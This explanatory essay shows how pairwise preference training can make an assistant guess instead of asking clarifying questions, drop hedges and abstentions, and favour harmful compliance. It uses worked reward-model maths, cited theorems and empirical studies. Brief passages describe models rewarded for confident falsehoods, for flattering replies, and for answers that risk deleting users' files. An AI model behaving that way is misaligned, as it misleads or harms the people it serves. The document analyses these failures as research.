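# Desirable AI behaviors that win on average but lose most pairwise comparisons

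## How can a behavior lose most comparisons and still be better on average?

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They then train the assistant to give answers that people would pick, which shapes much of its manner.

Pairwise comparison can undervalue behaviors that are slightly worse for the user in most cases but prevent a large loss in a few. Examples include asking a clarifying question before answering, hedging (signaling uncertainty with wording such as "I'm not sure, but"), abstaining (declining to answer because the assistant does not know), and conservative refusal (declining all or part of a request because it might cause harm). Any of these can lose most of its side-by-side comparisons and still do more good on average than the answer that beats it.

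Suppose that of the users who ask an assistant "How do I clear out my old project folder?", 70% want to delete the files and 30% want to move them to an archive. The assistant can assume the user wants to delete them and reply at once with a delete command. That reply is worth +10 to users who want to delete the files and −20 to users who want to archive them, because they lose their files. Or the assistant can ask which the user wants. Asking is worth +7 to everyone, because they all get the right answer but have to send one more message.

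| Reply | Users who mean A (70%) | Users who mean B (30%) | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer that assumes A | +10 | −20 | 1 | 70% |
| Clarifying question | +7 | +7 | 7 | 30% |

If users see both replies, with a fair idea of where each one leads, the 70% who mean A prefer the direct answer, because it is worth 10 to them and the question is worth 7. The 30% who mean B prefer the question, because it is worth 7 to them and the direct answer is worth −20. The direct answer therefore has a win rate, or share of comparisons won, of 70%. Its mean utility, the average value over all the cases in which the assistant uses it, is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, against 7 for the question. The direct answer leaves people who mean A 3 points better off than the question does, but it leaves people who mean B 27 points worse off. The clarifying question is an undervalued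 behavior because it has higher mean utility than the direct answer but wins fewer than half of their comparisons.

The result holds for a range of payoffs. If the question were worth 2 points to everyone, or 9, the votes would still split 70 to 30 and the question would still be the better policy. If it were worth only half a point, the votes would split the same way, but the direct answer would be the better policy. A poor win rate therefore doesn't prove either that a behavior is undervalued or that it is bad.

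### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Comparison data, also called preference data, record which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a pair that is easy to judge: two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, one that mentions the scattering of short wavelengths and one that ends with "it's basically just physics." The raters may be paid professionals or ordinary chatbot users who are shown two replies at once. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models.

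Many collection forms ask for a grade as well as a choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset whose raters were told to mark the winner as slightly better, better or much better. If two answers were otherwise tied, raters had to choose the shorter one, which counts against a hedge when the rater sees no use for it. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice when raters disagree. A 70–30 split in favor of the direct answer is then recorded only as a win for that answer.

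The choices are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favored the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers left the "slightly better" verdicts out of their later model tests because they were too inconsistent.

To turn such records into something a training algorithm can use, developers usually fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one answer beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

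P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything else that influenced the rater "hidden context". In the folder case, the hidden context is what the user meant.

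Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty with strength β keeps the assistant close to its starting behavior, so the algorithm maximizes the average score minus β times the distance from that behavior. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β lets the model move further. With β at 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 150. If the two started out equally likely, the higher-scoring answer now appears more than 99% of the time.

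Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same job without a separate reward model. The formula just given relates an answer's score to its probability, so we can write the score in terms of the assistant's own probabilities, put that into the Bradley-Terry formula, and train directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert's *Lecture 6* works through the derivation line by line. DPO still uses the same comparisons, so it lacks any information they fail to record.

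Developers have since moved much of their training to rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct result in mathematics. They use comparisons when a program can't check the answer, which is very often the case when a model must decide whether to ask, hedge or decline.

### Five reasons a single comparison can miss value

**The behavior prevents a rare but large loss.** In the folder case, the loss is rare because it affects few users. It can also be rare because few prompts lead to it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice on one prompt, which is worth 100. Model B has the nicer style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is far better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example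 of a college-admissions assistant. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but means some students never learn how they could afford college.

Each rater in these examples accurately reports which response served them better on that prompt. The totals are misleading because they give mild and strong preferences the same weight, and they would have come out right if raters had also recorded how much was at stake for them. The remaining reasons are harder to deal with because the verdict itself is mistaken or leaves something out. For example, a rater who believes a fluent falsehood will readily mark it "much better," so recording the strength of the preference would not correct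 the error.

**The benefit comes in a later turn.** A clarifying question doesn't help the user until they reply, so it looks like a delay next to a finished answer. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that raters normally judge only the response to the final prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, makes the broader complaint that labels from a single session reward agreement and smoothness in the moment, even when this makes later outcomes worse.

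Researchers can wait to collect ratings until a clarifying question has led to an answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), raters answered the question and then judged whether the final output matched what they had meant. Ties went to the direct answer so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) had people compare whole exchanges. For 59% of 100 ambiguous questions, the majority preferred to answer a clarifying question and then get one fitting answer, while for 33% the majority preferred a list of answers covering every reading. The experiment did not compare clarifying questions with a confident guess.

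A confident false answer tends to beat both a hedged version and an honest "I don't know" when the rater cannot tell that it is false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says that labelers may reward confidence in a wrong answer and treats this as an ordinary problem with preference data.

Errors are easy to miss even in everyday matters. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in an assistant's advice on decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. In a pilot with 21 people, one participant caught a claim that contradicted its supporting source, and six caught a recommendation that broke a requirement in their own instructions. The participants were members of the public judging one answer at a time. A trained rater with time to look things up would presumably catch more.

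In the main experiment, with 180 people, participants whom the assistant first asked two clarifying questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing its advice, and more often accepted the advice unchanged, including its errors. So what raters overlook can lead them to rate a clarifying question too high as well as too low.

**The benefit falls on other people.** Suppose someone asks for help writing a message to trick an elderly relative out of money. A rater who judges as the user would, by how well the reply serves the request, will prefer the draft to a refusal, even though the refusal protects the relative. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer some evidence that the question put to raters matters here. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. They fitted one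 reward model to each half and tested both on jailbreak prompts, messages designed to draw out a harmful reply. The model fitted to the helpfulness verdicts scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model fitted to the harmlessness verdicts.

In the Pell Grant story, the low-income students were among the raters but were outvoted, so recording how strongly each rater felt could correct for that. Reweighting the recorded votes won't help in this case, because the relative appears nowhere in the data.

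**The behavior's value lies in a pattern over many answers.** Calibration, for example, is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model that says "I'm about 70% sure" on a hundred questions and gets 70 of them right is perfectly calibrated. Suppose raters with an answer key compare each of its answers with the same answer without the hedge. They prefer the plain version of the 70 correct answers, because it is shorter and its confidence is justified, and the hedged version of the 30 wrong ones. The hedge therefore loses 70 of the 100 comparisons, even though the raters know which answers are correct.

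The hedge is useful only across many answers. A reader who can tell these hundred answers, marked "70% sure", from another hundred marked "99% sure" knows which ones to look up. A second model could get the same 70 right but assign its "70%" and "99%" labels at random. Its hedges would be worthless, but many of its answers could still carry the same labels as the first model's, so no single comparison can distinguish the two models.

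### Which reasons apply to which behaviors

Rare, large losses bear on all four behaviors. The other reasons are more particular.

| Behavior | Usual small cost | What a single comparison can miss, besides a rare large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | One more message | The better answer that arrives a turn later; what the user really meant |
| Hedge | Longer, less assured wording | Whether the claim is true; whether the model's hedges track its errors |
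| Abstention | No answer at all | Whether the rival answer is false; whether the model abstains on the right questions |
| Conservative refusal | An unmet request | Harm to people other than the rater; sometimes, technical facts about how dangerous the request is |

When several reasons affect the same comparison, the count can be more lopsided than the folder case suggests. In that case, each user judged replies to their own request, so the people who meant B cast 30% of the votes. A paid rater who did not write the request has to guess what it meant. If every outside rater settles on the likelier reading, the direct answer wins every comparison, and the data does not show that some users lose their files. This is a strong reason to let people judge the replies to their own ambiguous requests. Lambert lists it as an open question whether people who write prompts should also judge the answers,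 since they may favor replies that flatter them.

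## What does a reward model learn from such comparisons?

Suppose users have compared the two replies in the folder case many thousands of times, and the direct answer has won 70% of the verdicts. A developer now fits a reward model to them. Training adjusts the scores to minimize a loss, which is large when the Bradley-Terry formula gives a low probability to the choice a rater actually made:

loss = average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

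If d is the direct answer's score minus the clarifying question's, the loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model therefore scores the direct answer about 0.85 points higher, although the clarifying question is worth 6 points more to users on average.

A lead of 0.85 predicts the vote split perfectly, and more votes of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. The score measures how often an answer wins, on a logistic scale, rather than how much good the answer does.

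Real datasets typically hold only one verdict on any pair of answers, as Whitfill and Slocum point out. The 70% then comes from many similar requests. The direct answer wins on 70% of them and the question wins on the rest, and the reward model can't predict from the text which will win. If a developer records only the majority's choice, the question never wins and the loss keeps falling as d grows, so only regularization or the end of training limits d.

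### From a small lead to a vanished behavior

In symbols, RLHF maximizes the following, where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the starting model's:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the e^(r/β) rule stated earlier. The direct answer's reward is ln(7/3) higher than the question's, so training multiplies the odds of the direct answer relative to the question by (7/3)^(1/β).

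| KL strength β | Direct answer's odds multiply by | Question's share after an even start | Question's share after a 99% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 30% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 15.5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 0.02% | 2% |

If the assistant asks half the time before training, then at β = 1 it ends up asking as often as raters vote for asking. At β = 0.1 it ends up almost never asking, even though nearly a third of the votes favored asking. Even if it had asked 99% of the time before training, it would end up asking 2% of the time at β = 0.1. A large β would preserve the behavior, but it would also limit every improvement that the comparisons get right.

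These figures describe the exact optimum, and real training runs often fall short of it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, applied RLHF to a small language model at four values of β, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In theory, the trained model's win rate over the starting model should rise steadily as β falls. They measured win rates of 55% at β = 1, 69% at 0.1, 64% at 0.01 and 70% at 0.001. They attribute the shortfall mainly to the difficulty of the optimization.

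### Why the other answers in the dataset matter

When a prompt has only two candidate replies, the reward model gives the higher score to whichever wins more than half of the votes. Most prompts allow many replies. For that case, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the other replies (Theorem 3.1). They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

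This can make a clarifying question score higher than the direct answer. Suppose the dataset also contains two vague replies about managing folders, worth 0 and 1 to every user. The direct answer beats each of them only 70% of the time, because users who mean B prefer a vague reply to losing their files. The question beats both every time.

| Reply | Against the other main reply | Against each vague reply | Borda count |
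|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Clarifying question | 30% | 100% | 77% |

The question now has the higher score, although it still loses 70–30 to the direct answer. With one vague reply instead of two, the question's Borda count would be 65% and the direct answer would still score higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove an identity that explains the reversal (Proposition 3.5). If each user ranks all the answers by their own utility, an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in those rankings. In the four-reply dataset, the question ranks one place below the direct answer for the 70% of users who mean A and three places above it for the 30% who mean B. The question has the higher Borda count because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. Without the vague replies, the question ranks only one place above the direct answer for users who mean B, so the direct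 answer comes out ahead because 0.3 × 1 is less than 0.7 × 1.

The number of replies in between is thus a rough measure of how much each user cares. But once a user ranks the direct answer last, it can't fall any further, so a loss of 20 points counts the same as a loss of 2,000. Similarly, if the utilities of a large set of answers follow a bell curve, an answer's percentile for a user changes quickly with its utility near the middle of the curve and hardly at all in the tails. Preference learning therefore gives extreme utilities less weight than an average would.

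In the Pell Grant example, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine that 80% of the students come from high-income families. If raters compare only two replies, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, the reply that mentions it loses 80–20 despite its higher mean utility. The Borda count would favor mentioning the grant only if doing so raised a reply by more than four places in a low-income student's ranking for every place it lowered the reply in a high-income student's ranking. That could happen with a large and varied set of alternatives, but not with two.

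The bias is against large stakes, so it can undervalue not only cautious behaviors but also bold ones that occasionally do enormous good. In a simulation by the same researchers, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number half of the time and nothing the other half. The gambles near 1 had the highest average value, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks those gambles below the better safe options.

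Because the Borda count averages over rivals, it also depends on which rivals the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO has the same dependence. In one example, two groups of users disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers. Raising its share to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, although nobody's preferences have changed. The paper also estimates utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. For 20% of the questions, some change in how often each option appeared would alter the Borda ranking.

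### The same votes can have opposite right answers

Even a cleverer algorithm could not reliably recover mean utility from these votes alone. The votes split 70–30 whether the question is worth 7 points to everyone or only half a point, yet asking is the better policy in the first case and guessing is better in the second. An algorithm that uses only the votes would choose the same policy in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

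Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version (Theorem 3.4). For any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone, there is some population whose mean utilities it ranks incorrectly, no matter how many comparisons it is given.

They also prove that the scores can rank answers by mean utility despite hidden context (Theorem 3.2). This holds when hidden context shifts the utility of each answer up or down at random, the shifts are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to this. The folder case doesn't, because the question is worth 7 to everyone, so hidden context doesn't shift its utility, while the direct answer is worth 9 points more than its average to 70% of users and 21 points less to the rest.

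*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, for any pair of answers, the one most raters prefer also has the higher average utility if deviations above the average are as common as equally large deviations below it. The paper proposes a training loss that counts only whether the scores order each pair as the rater did. In a simulation with artificial users modeled on real people, this loss cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help in the folder case, where it would return the majority's choice. The symmetry assumption fails for undervalued behaviors because they are slightly worse in most cases and much better in a few.

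Extra information about the raters can overcome the impossibility. Shirali and colleagues show that if a dataset records which verdicts came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much users disagree and partly correct DPO for it. If someone from every type of user judges every pair, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the developer can recover the average utility exactly. This works because the odds of all of them picking the first answer, rather than all picking the second, depend only on the sum of their utility differences. However, a DPO-style method with this guarantee must discard every pair on which the types disagree, at least when there are more than three types. Shirali and colleagues tested the approach on a Llama model with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the average user rose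 from 89.6% to 93.9%.

Types of user suit the Pell Grant example because family income stays the same from one question to the next. Knowing the type of user is not enough in the folder case, where the same person may want to delete one folder today and archive another tomorrow. A developer would have to record what each request meant as well as who made it.

### Noisy raters can help

So far, every user has always picked the reply that is better for them. Real raters are less consistent, presumably more so when little is at stake. A common model sets the probability that a user picks the direct answer to σ(s × the difference in utility), where s is the sharpness of the choice. When s is high, even a tiny difference decides the choice, but when it is low, users who care little pick either reply with nearly equal probability.

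In the folder case, users who mean A gain 3 points from the direct answer and users who mean B lose 27. The direct answer's overall win rate is therefore 0.7 σ(3s) + 0.3 σ(−27s).

| Sharpness s | Users who mean A pick the direct answer | Users who mean B pick the direct answer | Direct answer's win rate | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 1 | 95% | almost 0% | 67% | +0.69 |
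| 0.3 | 71% | almost 0% | 50% | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 6% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 43% | 49% | −0.06 |

At s = 0.1, the clarifying question wins. Users who mean A have little at stake, so their votes nearly cancel out, while users who mean B still vote for the question almost every time. With a lead of 0.32, RLHF with β = 0.1 would take a model that asks half the time to one that asks about 96% of the time. At s = 0.01, the lead is tiny, but dividing it by s gives −6, the true difference in mean utility. When s is small, the logistic curve is close to a straight line over the relevant range, so averaging votes is almost the same as averaging utilities.

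This only works if users make more errors when they care less. If every user picked the wrong button 20% of the time, however much they cared, the direct answer would still win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the votes. Users with mild preferences also have to err often, because the direct answer keeps its majority as long as the users who prefer it choose it more than about 71% of the time, even if no one else does.

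Aouad and colleagues describe the same limit in a two-group example, where 70% of users prefer one option by 1 unit and the other 30% dislike it by M units. With logistic choices, the reward model scores that option higher however large M is, although the average user is worse off with it once M exceeds 2.33. They also show that when utilities are linear in an answer's features and those features are normally distributed, standard fitting weights each user by the variance of their choices. Users with the strongest preferences therefore get the least weight, and someone who always picks the same way gets almost none because their variance is near zero.

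The impossibility result also holds when choices are noisy. Suppose s is again 0.1, and 10% of users gain 100 points from the direct answer while the other 90% lose 6. The direct answer still wins about 42% of comparisons, as in the table, but it is now better on average by 4.6 points. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem arises under every continuous model of noisy choice when the votes are anonymous.

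### How much value can this cost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how badly training can do in the worst case. They define distortion as the best average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users get a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

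They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for the sharpness of choices on that scale. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, so it is called S here. Utilities in the folder case span 30 points, so S = 30s.

Their first result applies to every method that gets one comparison per user. For some populations, its distortion is at least

(S/2) × (1 + e^−S) / (1 − e^−S)

when there are many options to choose from. This is about S/2 when S is large and falls toward 1 as S approaches zero, which fits the finding that noisy raters help. The proof builds a population in which all the votes tie. With S = 10, for instance, let 9% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91% value every answer except the special one at 0.02. The small group votes for the special answer almost every time. The large group leans slightly the other way, and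 the two effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits about 50–50. No method can tell the special answer from the rest, although its average utility is about five times as high.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL constraint, its distortion can reach roughly S and grows no faster than S², but with the constraint it can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues show this exponential growth using an example with three answers. Nearly everyone prefers answer C to both A and B, and the dataset consists mostly of comparisons against C. Answer B picks up a few wins from a tiny minority that loves it. Answer A is moderately good for everyone else but almost never beats C, so it gets a lower score than B. If the starting model hardly ever writes C and the KL constraint keeps it that way, RLHF favors B over A.

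How often this happens is a separate question. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reanalyzes RLHF with a cap on the reward scores, and its subtitle calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner". The conference version focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the starting model writes. This mismatch drives the three-answer example. Gölz and colleagues had left open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

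Nash learning from human feedback avoids the exponential case. It drops the single score per answer and looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat more than half of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion equals the minimum above, for any KL limit and any way of sampling the comparisons. The competing policies include the one with the highest average utility. A policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with that one can't be arbitrarily worse, because under logistic choice a win rate constrains the policies' average utilities. RLHF lacks this protection because an answer can earn a high score by beating whatever else was common in the dataset.

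But Nash learning still works from win rates. With only two replies in the folder case and error-free voters, the policy that no rival beats is to give the direct answer every time. Nash learning removes the extra loss caused by an unlucky choice of comparison pairs, but not the loss caused by not knowing the stakes. A further concern is that a guarantee about the average user can hide a group that fares badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether the same bound can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

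These bounds are for the worst possible population. If we rescale the folder case to run from 0 to 1, the question averages 0.9 and the direct answer 0.7, so the distortion is about 1.3, while the bound at s = 1 is 15. The ratio also depends on where zero lies. On the original scale, the same two policies average 7 and 1, so their ratio is 7.

### Trade-offs between prompts

The discussion so far concerns people who want different things from the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove a separate theorem about a single developer who has settled preferences about which model to release and makes no mistakes. Even then, no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons of answers.

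The proof uses two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would produce the same comparison data, but they should release different models. An algorithm that uses only this data has to choose the same model for both developers, so it chooses the wrong model for one of them.

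Collecting more votes per pair wouldn't show how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with fixing dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the corrected answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two improvements equal importance.

The theorem matters only if the model can't give the best answer to every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum looked for signs of such trade-offs in a DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The total loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse reply, but it does indicate that training improved the fit on some prompts at the expense of others, with no information about which prompts mattered more. Habits such as asking or hedging seem especially vulnerable to this,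 because a model that learns to ask less on routine requests may also ask less on the few requests where asking prevents a disaster.

### The case for win rates and majorities

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the right target, and that researchers should understand all of preference learning through it. They set two conditions that a measure of a model's quality must meet to be justified by comparison data alone. For a single prompt with one fixed answer from each side, the measure must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. For a mixture of prompts or answers, it must weight each by how often it occurs. They prove that the only measures that meet both conditions are win rate and variants that first pass each preference probability through some increasing function. Every variant favors the direct answer in the folder case, because an increasing function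 gives 70% a higher value than 30%.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorems. Both sides accept that comparisons alone don't reveal the stakes. The first condition excludes any measure that would let a minority with a lot to lose outweigh a majority with little to gain. The two sides disagree about whether a developer should stay within the comparison data or use other information. Zhang and Ranganath are right that anything beyond win rate needs outside assumptions. Someone has to supply the values of 10, 7 and −20, and a developer who gets them badly wrong could do worse than by following the majority. But it seems odd to ignore that deleted files are harder to replace than a few seconds of typing just because the dataset doesn't record it.

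Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, go further and treat agreement with majorities as desirable. In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Many theorists hold that it should always come first, but the Borda count can rank another option above it. In the dataset with two vague replies, the direct answer is the Condorcet winner because it beats all three rivals 70–30, yet the question gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues would count that as a failure, though it is a success by mean utility.

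They then prove that the failure does not occur when exactly one person judges each pair, which they say is the usual practice. If a Condorcet winner exists in such data, the reward model gives it the highest score. They suggest this explains why RLHF works so well. When several people judge a pair, they recommend training only on the majority's choice, which would put the direct answer back in first place in the four-reply dataset.

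The theorem supports majority rule less strongly than it seems to, because when only one person judges each pair, the "majority" is that person's choice. It guarantees that scores agree with the recorded labels when those labels are consistent, but not that the labels reflect what most users want, let alone what serves them best.

Xiao and colleagues are uneasy about an assistant that always gives the majority's favorite answer. They propose that, where possible, it should give each answer in proportion to its support, so that a 60–40 split produces the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. In the folder case, the assistant would ask 30% of the time, for an average value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.8. This is better than the average of 1 from never asking, but well below the 7 from always asking.

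A better argument for limiting the influence of strong preferences is that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Giving these people more weight would also reward exaggeration. This matters more for contested opinions than for lost files, where an outsider can check how bad the loss was. Shirali and colleagues defend average utility as the natural goal for a single assistant that serves everyone, but they too regard the choice as social and political, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people extra weight.

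### When the problem doesn't arise

Pairwise votes and averages sometimes agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited data gives an answer the higher score if it is better for every user, whatever the hidden context. A clarifying question can also beat every direct answer when no single reading of the request has a majority. If a request has three equally likely meanings and a wrong guess is worse than being asked, each direct answer suits only a third of users, and the other two thirds prefer the question.

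The most important exception is a request whose text shows which case the assistant is in. In the folder case, the direct answer wins the vote whenever more than half of users want to delete their files. It has the higher average value only when more than 90% do, because nine users must each gain 3 points to offset one who loses 27. Comparisons therefore favor the answer with the lower average value only when the share is between 50% and 90%.

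Now suppose that half of the requests mention running out of disk space, and that 95% of the people who write those want to delete, compared with 45% of the people who write the rest. The overall share is still 70%, but a reward model that detects the mention can learn a different rule for each half. In the first half, the direct answer wins 95% of comparisons and averages 8.5, against the question's 7. In the second, it wins 45% and averages −6.5. The votes now favor the better reply in both halves, so an assistant trained on them would delete when the request mentions running out of space and ask otherwise.

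The clue helps only if it moves some requests out of the range between 50% and 90%. If it split the requests into one half where 80% of users want to delete and another where 60% do, the assistant would still learn to guess in both. A longer conversation, a look at the files or a memory of what the user did last time could move a request out of that range, provided the reward model sees the same information. If a request is still in the range after the assistant has read everything available, asking is worth more than guessing, but comparison data train the assistant to guess.

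## Does preference training make models ask fewer clarifying questions?

If raters tend to favor an immediate answer over a clarifying question, training on their comparisons should make a model ask fewer of them. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran an early, often-cited test of this prediction in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They studied grounding, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, and counted three forms of it. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a student describes leading the class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up takes the last message as understood and asks for more, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgment, such as "I see," only signals understanding.

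A model might ask a user what to do with old files, which is a clarification, or ask a traveler for a budget, which is closer to a follow-up. A drop in either kind of question would matter.

### Before and after training on comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people supported a stranger in distress, taught English, or persuaded someone to give to charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point, told it to play the expert, and recorded its message. They left that message out of the conversation for later turns, so the model and the human expert always responded to the same words. GPT-4 labeled both the experts' messages and GPT-3.5's.

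GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act, an average of shortfalls of 64% in follow-ups, 83% in acknowledgments and 85% in clarifications. The clarification figure comes from the teaching conversations alone, because the model never asked for clarification in the other two collections. But the human experts seldom asked either, with clarifications making up 3.8% of the teachers' messages, 3.1% of the supporters' and 0.3% of the persuaders'. Most of the missing acts were follow-ups and acknowledgments, and acknowledgments such as "I see" have little to do with asking questions.

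The gap between GPT-3.5 and humans also doesn't show which part of the training caused it. To find out, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons made by an AI judge. They also tested a family of Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, using either DPO or PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. The table gives the share of messages containing each kind of question in the emotional-support conversations.

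| Who wrote the messages | Follow-ups | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.05% |
| Mistral after SFT | 20.0% | 0.47% |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 0.93% |
| Llama before either step | 15.6% | 3.01% |
| Llama after SFT | 15.2% | 2.24% |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 2.11% |
| Llama after SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 2.58% |

Follow-ups fell by three or four points in all three comparisons, though the 95% confidence intervals for the Mistral figures overlap. Clarifications rose in Mistral, but they were so rare that the before and after figures each represent about ten messages or fewer. In Llama, clarifications fell slightly after DPO and rose after PPO. Their largest fall in Llama came during SFT, before any training on preference comparisons. The paper reports that grounding acts in the Llama models fell by an average of 7% after PPO, but that average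 combines falls in follow-ups and acknowledgments with a 15% rise in clarifications.

The paper has a stronger result about when the models ask. Shaikh and colleagues scored how well a model's timing of each act matched the human expert's, with 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. As DPO on Mistral went on, agreement fell for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 across the saved versions of the model. But clarifications scored 12 before DPO and 10 after, each with a margin of error of more than 12 points, which is too noisy to show that DPO worsened their timing.

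OpenAI's models differed more from each other than any of these did. A GPT-3.5 model trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages, about as often as the humans, while the ChatGPT version asked them in 11%. OpenAI has kept the training of both models secret, so nobody outside the company can say whether training on comparisons caused the difference.

### Do raters actually prefer the answer?

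Shaikh and colleagues also searched UltraFeedback for answers that contain a question of any kind, and found one in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Answers with a question therefore won at most 43% of their comparisons with answers that had none. That figure (13.8 out of 32.2) assumes that no pair had a question in both answers, and any such pairs would lower it.

Answers with questions lose more often than they win in this dataset, and a small β can turn a modest disadvantage into a large one. But the count includes rhetorical questions and closing offers of more help. It also doesn't control for the rest of the answer, so the answers with questions may have lost because they were worse in other ways. The verdicts came from an AI judge, so they are only indirect evidence about human raters.

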